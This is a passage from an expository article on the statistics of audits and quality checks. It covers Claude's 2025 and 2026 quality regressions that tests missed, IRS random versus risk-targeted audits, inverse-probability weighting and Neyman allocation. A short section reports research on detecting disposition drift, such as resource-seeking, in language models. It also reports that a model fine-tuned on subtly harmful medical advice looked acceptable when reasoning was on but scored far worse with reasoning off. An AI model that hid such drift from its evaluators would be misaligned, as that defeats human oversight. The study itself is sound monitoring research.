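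Reviews before payment and quality control reviews can't replace each other. Reviews before payment prevent errors, and they work best when staff concentrate on suspicious cases. Because those cases contain errors far more often than the whole caseload does, the share of errors found can't be used to estimate the state's rate. Quality control reviews cover about a thousand random cases in a typical state, which is enough for a rough estimate of that rate but far too few to prevent many errors directly.

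Staff must also treat the randomly sampled cases like all the others. If they took extra care over cases they knew were in the sample, the measured error rate would fall but payments in other cases would be no more accurate. The National Governors Association complains in its *Key Takeaways* that USDA limits how closely quality control teams may work with the staff who run the program, and that this slows the response to recurring errors. There is a reason for some separation, though. After reviews of the integrity of states' quality control systems, USDA published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016.

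## Two declines in Claude's quality that tests missed

Anthropic has twice explained why its Claude language models got worse for weeks without its tests detecting the decline. Users noticed first both times. Anthropic's reports don't give the number of items in its tests, so outsiders can't calculate the tests' power, but they include enough detail about each fault to judge whether a larger test would have found it.

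### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in Claude's quality to three bugs in the systems that run its models. On 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spreads traffic across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

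The other two bugs appeared in late August. A configuration error on one type of chip occasionally made models produce text that should almost never appear, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. A rewrite of the code that selects each token (a word or piece of a word) exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspects it also affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

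Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic released the fixes between 2 and 18 September.

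### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The faults described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* came from changes to the product. Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API, the interface other software uses to access Claude.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
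- On 26 March, it released code to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

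Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and the staff's own use of Claude Code all missed the deletion bug. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and measured the effect of individual lines in Claude's instructions by removing them. On one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems.

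### How a fault disappears in an average

Suppose a fault touches a share s of all items and raises their failure rate by Δ, while the other items fail as often as before. The average failure rate is then

(1 − s)p₀ + s(p₀ + Δ) = p₀ + sΔ,

so it rises by only sΔ. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of that rise, a fault that touches half as many items takes about four times as many checks to detect.

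Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of answers normally fail and that misrouting adds 25 points. The sample-size formula from the first section, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, then gives:

| Share of requests misrouted | Rise in average failure rate | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's Bedrock platform) | 0.045 points | 1.45 million |
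| 0.8% (Sonnet 4, early August) | 0.2 points | 74,000 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 4 points | 225 |

Most of those 74,000 checks are needed only to average out failures unrelated to the fault. A uniform sample of 1,600 answers would contain about 13 misrouted ones, and about four of those would fail, compared with fewer than one without the fault. An auditor who examined those 13 separately would have about an 80% chance of detecting the fault. In the pooled sample, the three extra failures would be too few to notice among 80 ordinary ones.

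The auditor has to know which group to look at, or test many groups and accept a stricter alarm threshold for each. With 20 groups, dividing the false-alarm rate evenly among them raises the requirement from 13 answers in the affected group to about 25, or a total sample of about 3,100. Kübler and colleagues' test for this situation measures the drop on each type of task relative to its noise, takes the largest, and uses simulation to work out how often an unchanged model would produce a drop that large on at least one type. In their experiments, this test had the most power when only one type of task got worse, but pooling all the tasks worked better when the damage was widespread.

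### Too few items, or none of the right kind

A larger sample helps only if it includes items that can fail because of the fault. If the fault raises the failure rate by Δ on the items it affects, and those items make up a share t of a test, the test's overall failure rate rises by tΔ. When t is zero, the expected change is zero however many items the test contains. Similarly, the sample used to calculate the US food-aid error rate leaves out families whom a state wrongly turned away.

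The deletion bug is the clearest failure of coverage. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so an automated test that runs from start to finish without a break could not trigger it, however many times it ran. Staff do leave sessions idle, but two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard for them to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also points out that staff and customers were using different builds of the program.

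Poor coverage is also a more likely reason than low power that tests missed the misrouted requests. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier tests didn't pass through the faulty routing. Even if they had, low power would have made the error hard to detect. A test of ordinary size would have had little chance of detecting it when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and the share was 16% for only an hour.

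The tests may have missed the stray characters because of what they measured. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the declines partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a test that grades only the final result can pass an answer with a Thai word in the middle. Searching for such words directly would have taken little effort. They almost never belong in an answer to an ordinary English question, so nearly every one would be an error. If one answer in 10,000 contained such a word, a program that scanned 30,000 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

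The compiler bug occurred only with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Tests under other conditions could not have found it, and tests under the right conditions might have needed many repetitions. Engineers failed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4 even when they knew what they were looking for.

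Anthropic's internal evaluations did detect the effect of lowering the reasoning effort. Medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company decided that the shorter waits justified the loss in quality, but users disagreed. The evaluations may have understated the loss, or Anthropic may have misjudged what its customers wanted, but a larger sample of the same tasks would only have measured the small drop more precisely.

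The length limit is harder to classify. A broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop, and InfoQ concludes that the original set was too narrow. That is plausible, but the original set may instead have contained suitable tasks, just too few to detect a drop that small.

### How many tasks a 3-point drop requires

Suppose the old version passes 70% of tasks and the new one 67%. If the old pass rate is known exactly, detecting the drop takes about 1,470 tasks on the new version. If both rates are unknown and each version is tested on a separate set of tasks, it takes about 2,960 tasks per version. If Anthropic meant a relative drop of 3%, the pass rate would fall from 70% by only 2.1 points, and detecting that would take about twice as many tasks.

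Running both versions on the same tasks is much cheaper. How much cheaper depends on the share of tasks where their results differ, by the formula from Kübler and colleagues in the first section:

| Comparison | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | 5,920 | 5,920 |
| Same tasks, results differ on 21% | 1,440 | 2,890 |
| Same tasks, results differ on 10% | 690 | 1,370 |
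| Same tasks, results differ on 5% | 340 | 690 |

In the 10% case, the versions differ on about 69 tasks. The new version fails about 45 of these and the old version about 24. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, uses a two-sided version of the same formula. It treats a gain of 3.0 points as more informative than a gain of 3.5 on the same number of questions, because far fewer results differed in the comparisons behind the 3.0-point gain.

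The row that applies depends largely on how much each version's results vary from run to run. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model or moved it to other hardware or software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of results changed, even at a setting meant to make the output repeatable. Results differ more between different models. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs and found that, with one run per question, the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 70%, that is 0.21, which corresponds to the second row of the table.

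Wang's example of how much repeated runs can help uses two models trained from the same starting point and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth as large as the noise between runs. If that ratio also held for two versions of Claude Code, running each version three times on each of about 500 tasks would be enough to detect a 3-point drop. That takes about 3,000 runs, slightly more than the 2,880 needed to run each version once on 1,440 tasks, so repetition is most useful when good tasks are hard to write.

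The chance of detecting a true 3-point drop is about 43% with one run of each version on 500 tasks. Smaller tests can detect only large effects. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects. A test with 50 tasks can detect a drop of about 16 points by Wang's rule of thumb. Mature products may need larger and harder tests, according to the guide.

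Noise can also produce an apparent 3-point drop. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model's score on a single pass through the tasks had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. Two passes with an unchanged system would therefore show a drop of 3 points or more at least 8% of the time. Anthropic found its 3% drop after trying several evaluations and removing various lines, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would show a drop by chance. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing a line of instructions is also easy, so the company had reason to act before it had strong proof.

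Differences in test setup can have an effect of the same size, and adding more tasks won't remove it. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of programming tasks, rose by 6 points when engineers removed the limits on computing resources. On SWE-bench, giving the model five times the memory added about 1.5 points. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match. Engineers comparing two versions of a product should run both on the same tasks with the same resources, preferably at the same time, because Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day.

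### What a clean result can still hide

A test that finds no significant drop may have ruled out a large one, or it may have been too noisy to rule out anything. To tell these apart, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale, and calls two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within that limit. With 220 prompts, the overall 95% interval extended about 0.11 points either way. Narrowing it to 0.05 points either way would take about 1,100 prompts.

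His method suits faults like those of 2025, when changes to the serving system were not supposed to affect the answers. For each prompt, he takes two answers from the unmodified model. The average difference in quality between them should be zero. He also includes a faster way of running the model that provably leaves the distribution of its answers unchanged. If these answers score differently, the likely cause is a software bug. This check caught two bugs during his work.

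Whether a test detects a decline still depends on its prompts. When Kaplan stored a model's weights at 3-bit precision to make it cheaper to run, its score fell by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but by 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. A test with only the easier problems would have shown almost no decline.

In a second study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) looked for changes in behaviours such as seeking more resources than a task needs. Whenever he found no change, he reported how large a change the data could not rule out, defined as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. He also reported a minimum detectable effect of about 3 points for one model on 30 questions with six wordings each, but between 11 and 23 points on a set of 35 harmful requests.

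A well-measured result can still be misleading outside the conditions of the test. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave acceptable answers only 1.2 points less often than the same model trained on correct advice (95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher). With reasoning switched off, the model trained on the mostly harmful advice scored 30 points lower. Asking more questions with reasoning switched on would have narrowed the interval but not revealed this difference. Kaplan's preliminary run also showed dilution, as two of seven traits shifted clearly but the overall score did not move.

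A more precise measurement can sometimes replace a larger sample. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. Their test can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. It can't show whether a change has made the model's answers worse, and it covers only the route its requests take. Using it to monitor Anthropic's API in spring 2026 would have missed all three faults, because they were in Claude Code.

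### User complaints as evidence

Users found both declines because they used Claude under conditions that the tests lacked. They left sessions idle, and their requests went through the live routing system. Regular users could also compare Claude's work with its work on the same project a few weeks earlier, which is an informal paired comparison.

Complaints can provide a lot of statistical information. Suppose that every failed answer in the hypothetical example above is equally likely to lead to a complaint. When misrouting affects 0.8% of requests, failures rise from 5% to 5.2%, so complaints rise by 4%. If complaints arrive independently and their normal rate is known, detecting that rise takes about 3,900 of them. That is close to the number of failures in the random sample of 74,000 answers, but auditors don't have to read the answers to find these failures because users have already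 reported them. When misrouting affects 16% of requests, complaints rise by 80%, and a dozen or so are enough to detect the increase.

Real complaints are much less regular. An outage or a widely shared post can easily change their number by more than 4%, and collecting more of them doesn't remove that variation. In 2025, Anthropic could not separate the early complaints from normal variation, but complaints spiked on 29 August, when the misrouted share began to rise. Engineers did not immediately connect the spike with that day's change in traffic, because the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms.

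Complaints are also self-selected. In its guide, Anthropic calls user feedback sparse and skewed towards severe problems, and notes that users rarely explain why something failed. Some failures produce no complaints. One user quoted by InfoQ observed that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but can go unnoticed for several steps in an automated process. In a claims system like the one in the first section, clinics would complain about wrongly refused payments but have little reason to report overpayments, so an auditor who relied on complaints would miss the overpayments.

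A large collection of user data doesn't solve this. During the 2026 decline, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude doing less research before editing code, which fits the faults Anthropic later described. Her data can establish that behaviour changed in those sessions, but not how many customers had the same experience, because the sessions were not a random sample of everyone's. Tool calls within a session also tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 234,760.

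Specific complaints are most useful for deciding what to test. If several users report that Claude becomes forgetful after a break, an engineer can create sessions with an idle hour and run them with and without the latest change. If the change raised the failure rate from a known 5% to 30%, testing about 13 such sessions would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Anthropic could then count the sessions in its logs that had been idle for more than an hour to find out how many customers the problem had reached.

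## US tax audits: random checks alongside risk-selected ones

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses operational audits to collect unpaid tax and research audits to measure how much tax is unpaid. It selects returns that seem likely to contain large errors for operational audits, but chooses returns for research audits at random, including many that look ordinary. Research audits cost more and collect less, and the IRS has cut them from about 14,000 a year to about 4,000.

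### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS has traditionally used a stratified random sample for its research, sorting returns into groups by income, self-employment and the tax credits claimed, then choosing returns at random within each group. The sample has historically included about 15,000 returns a year, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study by university researchers and IRS staff. Examiners go through almost every line of these returns.

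Operational audits look only at specific issues. The IRS selects many of them using a risk score called the Discriminant Function (DIF), which estimates from the entries on a return how likely an audit is to change the tax substantially. A higher score makes an audit more likely. The IRS fits the DIF formula to the results of research audits, not operational ones.

Research audits also supply much of the evidence for the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports the IRS's estimate of $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016.

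### What operational audits miss

Suppose a risk score selects 1% of returns for audit and auditors find errors in 60% of them, while 10% of the other returns contain errors. The overall error rate is then 10.5%. An agency with results only from the selected audits could not tell whether the error rate among the other 99% was 2%, 10% or 30%.

Suppose a new way of hiding income spreads, and the error rate among the unselected returns doubles to 20%. The overall rate rises to 20.4%, but the operational audits still find errors 60% of the time, because the score reflects older forms of evasion and ranks returns that use the new one too low to be audited. A random sample of about 70 returns would have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

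TIGTA (2025), the inspector general who oversees the IRS, calls the no-change rate a key metric. This is the share of audits that end without changing the tax owed. It measures how often the returns selected by the score turn out to be correct, but not how many incorrect returns the score misses. Retraining the score on its own selections could make it miss more, because the returns that the old score ranked low would never enter the training data.

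### A smaller random sample, chosen with AI

GAO lists the approximate number of research audits of individual returns:

| Tax year | Research audits |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 to 2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The drop in sample size after 2001 reduced precision only slightly, because the IRS began to combine three years of audits into one estimate. The 2016 cut, which the IRS attributes to declining resources, did reduce precision. In 2024, officials expected the sample to stay at 4,000.

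The IRS chose half of the 2019 sample with AI models and has used them for the whole sample since 2020. The models predict how likely a return is to be wrong and how much tax is at stake. The IRS then draws two samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of error and draws at random from each group, so every return has a chance of selection. The second, of 2,500 returns, concentrates on those where an audit would probably change the tax a lot.

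The part of the programme that represents all taxpayers is therefore about a tenth of its former size. If half of all returns contained an error and the samples were uniform, comparing two years with 14,200 audits each would give 80% power to detect a change of 1.5 percentage points in that share. With 1,500 audits a year, the change would have to be 4.5 points. Changes in the amount of unpaid tax are even harder to detect.

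Estimates for smaller groups lose more precision. The sample used to include over 2,500 returns a year claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. For an error rate of 25%, 2,500 uniformly sampled returns give a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, while 500 give 3.8. In its 2018 guidelines, the White House asked for a margin of 3 points or less in estimates of improper payments, though later guidelines are more flexible.

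IRS officials told GAO that they were looking into adding operational audits to the estimates. More data would reduce the noise, but operational audits can't represent returns that had no chance of selection, so the IRS would have to rely on a model for those.

GAO also criticised the IRS for adopting the AI method before evaluating it. The IRS has since documented how the models work, but GAO reports that by May 2025 it had paused developing a validation process because of competing priorities. The old and new methods ran side by side only for tax year 2019. Comparing the no-change rates of 4,000 traditional audits and 1,500 audits from the first AI sample could reliably detect a difference of about 3.8 percentage points at best, so GAO is right that a proper evaluation may take years.

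After press reports in 2022 raised concerns about whether particular taxpayers had really been selected at random, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined the samples for 2017 and 2019. It confirmed that the IRS had selected the returns at random and that its programs contained no code to force the selection of specific people.

### Staff cuts and the missing tax gap report

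Between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, the IRS lost almost 10,000 of its auditing and collection staff, leaving 17,517. Audit revenue fell 35% in fiscal 2025, to $6.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the small business and self-employed division paused new audits from March to the end of September 2025. That division's examiners also do the research audits, so the pause may well have delayed those too.

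Hindustan Times' *America's New Tax Mantra* reported in April 2026 that some tax lawyers think people have become more willing to cheat since the cuts. Results from operational audits can't confirm this, because the IRS now does fewer of them and may be choosing them differently. Research audits could, but it would take years. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, six years after the last year it covered.

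For more recent years, the IRS publishes projections of the tax gap. Its projection of $688 billion for 2021 generally applies the compliance rates of 2014 to 2016 to a larger tax base, so it would have been about the same even if many more people had started cheating after 2016.

The latest published estimate of the tax gap is $696 billion, for 2022. The IRS planned to release a figure for 2023 in autumn 2025 but had not done so a year later (Bell, 2026, *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*). It was still missing on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*). The $606 billion estimate is lower because it subtracts late payments and money recovered through enforcement. A figure for 2023 could not show the effect of cuts that began in 2025. If it is another projection from old compliance rates, it won't show recent changes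 in taxpayers' behaviour either.

Even a large random sample would leave much of the tax gap uncertain, because examiners miss errors. Based on the audits alone, the gap from individuals' under-reporting is $145 billion, which the IRS raises to $278 billion with a statistical adjustment for missed errors. In a trial on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who do the research audits generally identified different potential problems. GAO notes that the adjustment would miss any problem that research-audit examiners generally fail to detect.

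### Weighting an uneven sample

When some items have a higher chance of selection than others, their plain average is misleading. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard version in 1952. If item i has the value yᵢ (for example, unpaid tax) and an inclusion probability of πᵢ, the estimated total for the population is

Ŷ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

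where the sum runs over the sampled items. An item with a 1-in-10 chance counts ten times, on behalf of itself and nine similar items that the auditor did not draw.

The estimate is unbiased: it is right on average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. An item contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is yᵢ. The estimate stays unbiased even if the risk score is poor, as long as the auditor knows the probabilities and none of them is zero. An item with no chance of selection always contributes nothing, so weighting can't correct for its absence.

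The price is variance. The average of an item's squared contribution is yᵢ²/πᵢ. Subtracting the square of the average gives its variance, and if the auditor selects items independently, these add up to

Var(Ŷ) = Σ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ,

where the sum now runs over the whole population. An item with $1,000 of unpaid tax and a 1-in-10 chance of selection adds either $10,000 or nothing to the estimate. With a 1-in-10,000 chance, it adds either $10 million or nothing.

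Risk-weighted sampling can reduce variance if the score is good. If every item's probability were exactly proportional to its unpaid tax, all the ratios yᵢ/πᵢ would be equal, and a sample of fixed size would give the right total every time. But variance can be high when items that the score ranks low have large errors. A minimum floor on πᵢ limits this effect, because no weight can then exceed one over the floor.

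### A floor for low-stakes decisions

The claims system in the first section decides a million claims a month, with a normal error rate of 5%. Suppose people can review 2,000 a month, and the system labels 90% of its decisions low-stakes. Under uniform sampling, 1,800 reviews a month go to low-stakes decisions. Detecting a one-point rise in their error rate takes 3,118 reviews, or 1.7 months.

An operator might prefer to use nearly all its reviews on high-stakes decisions. If low-stakes decisions get only 5% of the reviews, or 100 a month, the same rise takes 31 months to detect. A minimum of 30%, or 600 a month, cuts the time to 5.2 months.

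The effective sample size for the overall error rate also changes. If a group makes up a share W of all decisions and gets n reviews, and the variance σ² of a single review is the same in both groups, the overall estimate has a variance of

σ²(W₁²/n₁ + W₂²/n₂).

The mean of a uniform sample of size n has a variance of σ²/n, so the effective sample size is 1 divided by the bracketed sum. At a 5% share, that is 1/(0.9²/100 + 0.1²/1,900), or about 123.

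| Share of reviews for low-stakes decisions | Months to detect a one-point rise among them | Months for the same rise among high-stakes decisions | Effective sample size, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (uniform) | 1.7 | 15.6 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1,220 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 2.2 | 737 |
| 5% | 31 | 1.6 | 123 |

When only 5% of reviews go to low-stakes decisions, the 1,900 reviews of high-stakes decisions hardly improve the overall estimate. Even if people reviewed every high-stakes decision, the effective sample size would stay at about 123, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the low-stakes decisions, which make up 90% of the total. Each error found in the 100 low-stakes reviews adds 9,000 errors to the estimate. The true number of low-stakes errors is 45,000 a month, but the estimate has a standard error of almost 20,000. Raising the low-stakes share of reviews to 30%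 reduces the standard error to about 8,000.

The 30% floor delays detection of a one-point rise in the high-stakes group only slightly, from 1.6 to 2.2 months, and speeds up detection in the low-stakes group by more than two years. A one-point rise among low-stakes decisions causes 9,000 extra errors a month, so about 281,000 would accumulate before detection with a 5% share, compared with 47,000 with the floor. These times assume a single test, run once enough reviews are in. A later section covers sequential tests on weighted samples.

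If the system wrongly labels important decisions low-stakes, most of the resulting harm will be in the group that gets the fewest reviews. The minimum review rate is partly there to catch those labeling errors.

### Neyman's rule for dividing a sample

Jerzy Neyman, who also gave his name to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published a rule in 1934 for dividing a fixed number of reviews between groups so that the overall estimate has the lowest possible variance. One more review in a group reduces the variance by about W²σ²/n², where σ is now that group's own standard deviation. If this gain were larger in one group than in another, moving a review there would improve the estimate. At the best division the gains are therefore equal, which requires

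n proportional to Wσ.

Larger groups and more variable groups get more reviews. If reviews cost more in one group, the auditor also divides that group's Wσ by the square root of the cost per review.

Suppose the claims system has an error rate of 5% for low-stakes decisions and 20% for high-stakes ones. The standard deviations are then 0.218 and 0.4, and the rule gives low-stakes decisions 83% of the reviews. The variance is only about 5% lower than with uniform sampling. Giving low-stakes decisions 5% of the reviews would be optimal only if the high-stakes standard deviation were 171 times the low-stakes one. For yes-or-no errors, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, which is less than three times 0.218.

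The answer changes if the auditor wants to estimate the total harm from errors instead of their number. If both groups have the same error rate but a high-stakes error does 20 times as much harm, the standard deviation of harm is 20 times as large for high-stakes decisions. Neyman's rule then gives low-stakes decisions 31% of the reviews, close to the floor in the example. An operator who gives them 5% is either acting as if a high-stakes error did 171 times as much harm or not trying to estimate total harm.

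The rule requires the standard deviations in advance, and estimates from small samples can be badly wrong. If 1% of low-stakes decisions are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain no errors 37% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and an auditor who followed the rule mechanically would give the group no reviews the next month. Without a minimum number of reviews for each group, the audit would never detect a later rise in that group's error rate.

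### Testing the trade-off on past audits

Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single set of audits could both collect money and measure the average error. They treated the returns in the IRS's research audits for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Because the IRS had already audited every return, the researchers knew what any selection method would have found.

In each simulated year, a method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit, and it then estimated the average tax adjustment across all the returns. Audits take time, so the results reached the model a year late, and the first two years of selections were random. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, made the predictions using 500 pieces of information about each return. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data.

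Greedy selection takes the 600 returns with the highest predicted adjustments. A second approach picks some returns at random and the rest greedily. Optimism-based selection adds a bonus to returns where the trees disagree, on the theory that an uncertain return might be very profitable and auditing it will at least give the model new information. All three can estimate the average by applying the model's predictions to every return. The second approach can also estimate it from the random audits alone.

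The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in five steps:

1. The model predicts the adjustment for every return.
2. A formula converts the predictions to risk weights. One setting controls how strongly the weights favour high predictions.
3. The method sorts returns with similar weights into bins.
4. It repeatedly picks a bin, with a probability proportional to the bin's average weight, and then a return at random from that bin.
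5. After the audits, it estimates the average by inverse-probability weighting.

An optional minimum selection probability for each bin keeps low-risk returns in the sample and so prevents extreme weights. The method can also reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.

In the results below, bias is the average percentage error of the estimate, and spread is its standard deviation across repetitions. An audit counts as no-change if it changes the tax by less than $200.

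| Selection and estimate | Revenue | Bias | Spread | No-change audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, model estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimism-based, model estimate | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Greedy with a random share, model estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
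| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

All the targeted methods collected more than three times as much as random selection. The differences between the targeted methods are small and their confidence intervals overlap, so the study doesn't establish that greedy selection collects more than Adaptive Bin Sampling. The 4.3% error in the fourth row is probably due to chance, since a random sample is unbiased in theory and this one was small.

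The optimism bonus brought no clear benefit. The model's errors were larger for people with high incomes, so the bonus led to more audits of them without collecting more money. The greedy random forest also chose people with higher incomes than those chosen by a greedy version of a simpler model resembling the IRS's own score. Henderson and colleagues see this as a possible answer to concerns about how audits are distributed across income groups, but caution that research audits may measure evasion by the highest earners poorly.

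Adaptive Bin Sampling's advantage is smaller than Henderson and colleagues suggest. They say it can keep the variance to 1.7 times that of a random sample, but 1.7 is the ratio of the standard deviations, and the variance is 2.8 times as large. Six hundred audits chosen this way give an estimate of the average about as precise as 216 random ones would, while collecting 3.2 times as much money.

In a single year, the biased estimates are also closer to the truth. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 19% for greedy selection and 10% for the model estimate with a random share, against 25% for the better version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues still reject the biased estimates because many public agencies need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. Another reason to reject them is that spread shrinks as the number of audits grows, but bias may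 not. If the biases stayed the same, Adaptive Bin Sampling would become more accurate than greedy selection at about 1,200 audits a year, and more accurate than the model estimate with a random share at about 8,800. A model with more data would probably become less biased, so the actual thresholds may be higher.

A constant bias would do little harm to comparisons between years, because it would affect each year in the same way. But a model's bias depends on the returns it was trained on, and could change as soon as people found a new way to evade tax. An agency that used only the model might then mistake a change in bias for a change in compliance, or miss a real change. Model-assisted estimates, the subject of the next section, are meant to combine the low spread of a model's estimates with protection against its bias.

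### The burden on honest taxpayers

Random audits inconvenience many people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation, 53% of random audits ended without a meaningful change, compared with 37% of audits under greedy selection. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that such audits can seem unfair and make people less compliant afterwards. Research audits also cover nearly the whole return, so they take more of an honest taxpayer's time than ordinary audits do.

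Random audits also forgo some revenue, because an examiner can spend weeks on a correct return. Vox's *Biden invested big in more tax audits* describes research estimating that each dollar spent on auditing returns $5 from low-income taxpayers and $12 from high-income ones, much of it because people report more income in the years after an audit.

The total cost is modest, though. The IRS opened 205,000 audits in fiscal 2025, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service figures quoted by Money. Four thousand research audits equal about 2% of that. If each displaced one average audit and collected nothing, the loss would be about $130 million of the year's $6.5 billion in audit revenue. If each displaced three, because research audits take longer, the loss would be about $380 million. Both estimates leave out later effects on compliance, but also the money that research audits collect.

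However, the IRS needs random audits to decide whom to target. It uses their results to fit the DIF score, and in the simulation targeting more than tripled revenue. If random audits improve targeted revenue by 2% to 6%, they pay for themselves. They may also spare more honest people than they burden. At a no-change rate of 53%, 4,000 random audits a year would burden about 2,100 honest people. Lowering the no-change rate of the 205,000 operational audits by one percentage point would spare about as many.

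I find this reply convincing as a defence of random audits, but it doesn't show that the IRS needs 4,000 or 15,000 of them, or that it should sample everyone equally. Adaptive Bin Sampling shows that an agency can direct most of its audits at risky returns and still produce an unbiased estimate, provided every return keeps a known chance of selection.

The case for random checks gets stronger as the IRS relies more on its models. KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has defended its enforcement record by saying that technology now targets audits more efficiently. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO asks the agency to evaluate the models that choose high-income returns. A full evaluation would have to include random audits of returns that the models passed over. If 5% of those returns normally contain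 a large error, detecting a rise to 7% takes about 820 audits, which is more than half of the current random sample of 1,500 covering taxpayers at all incomes.

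## Using AI predictions to choose which items people check

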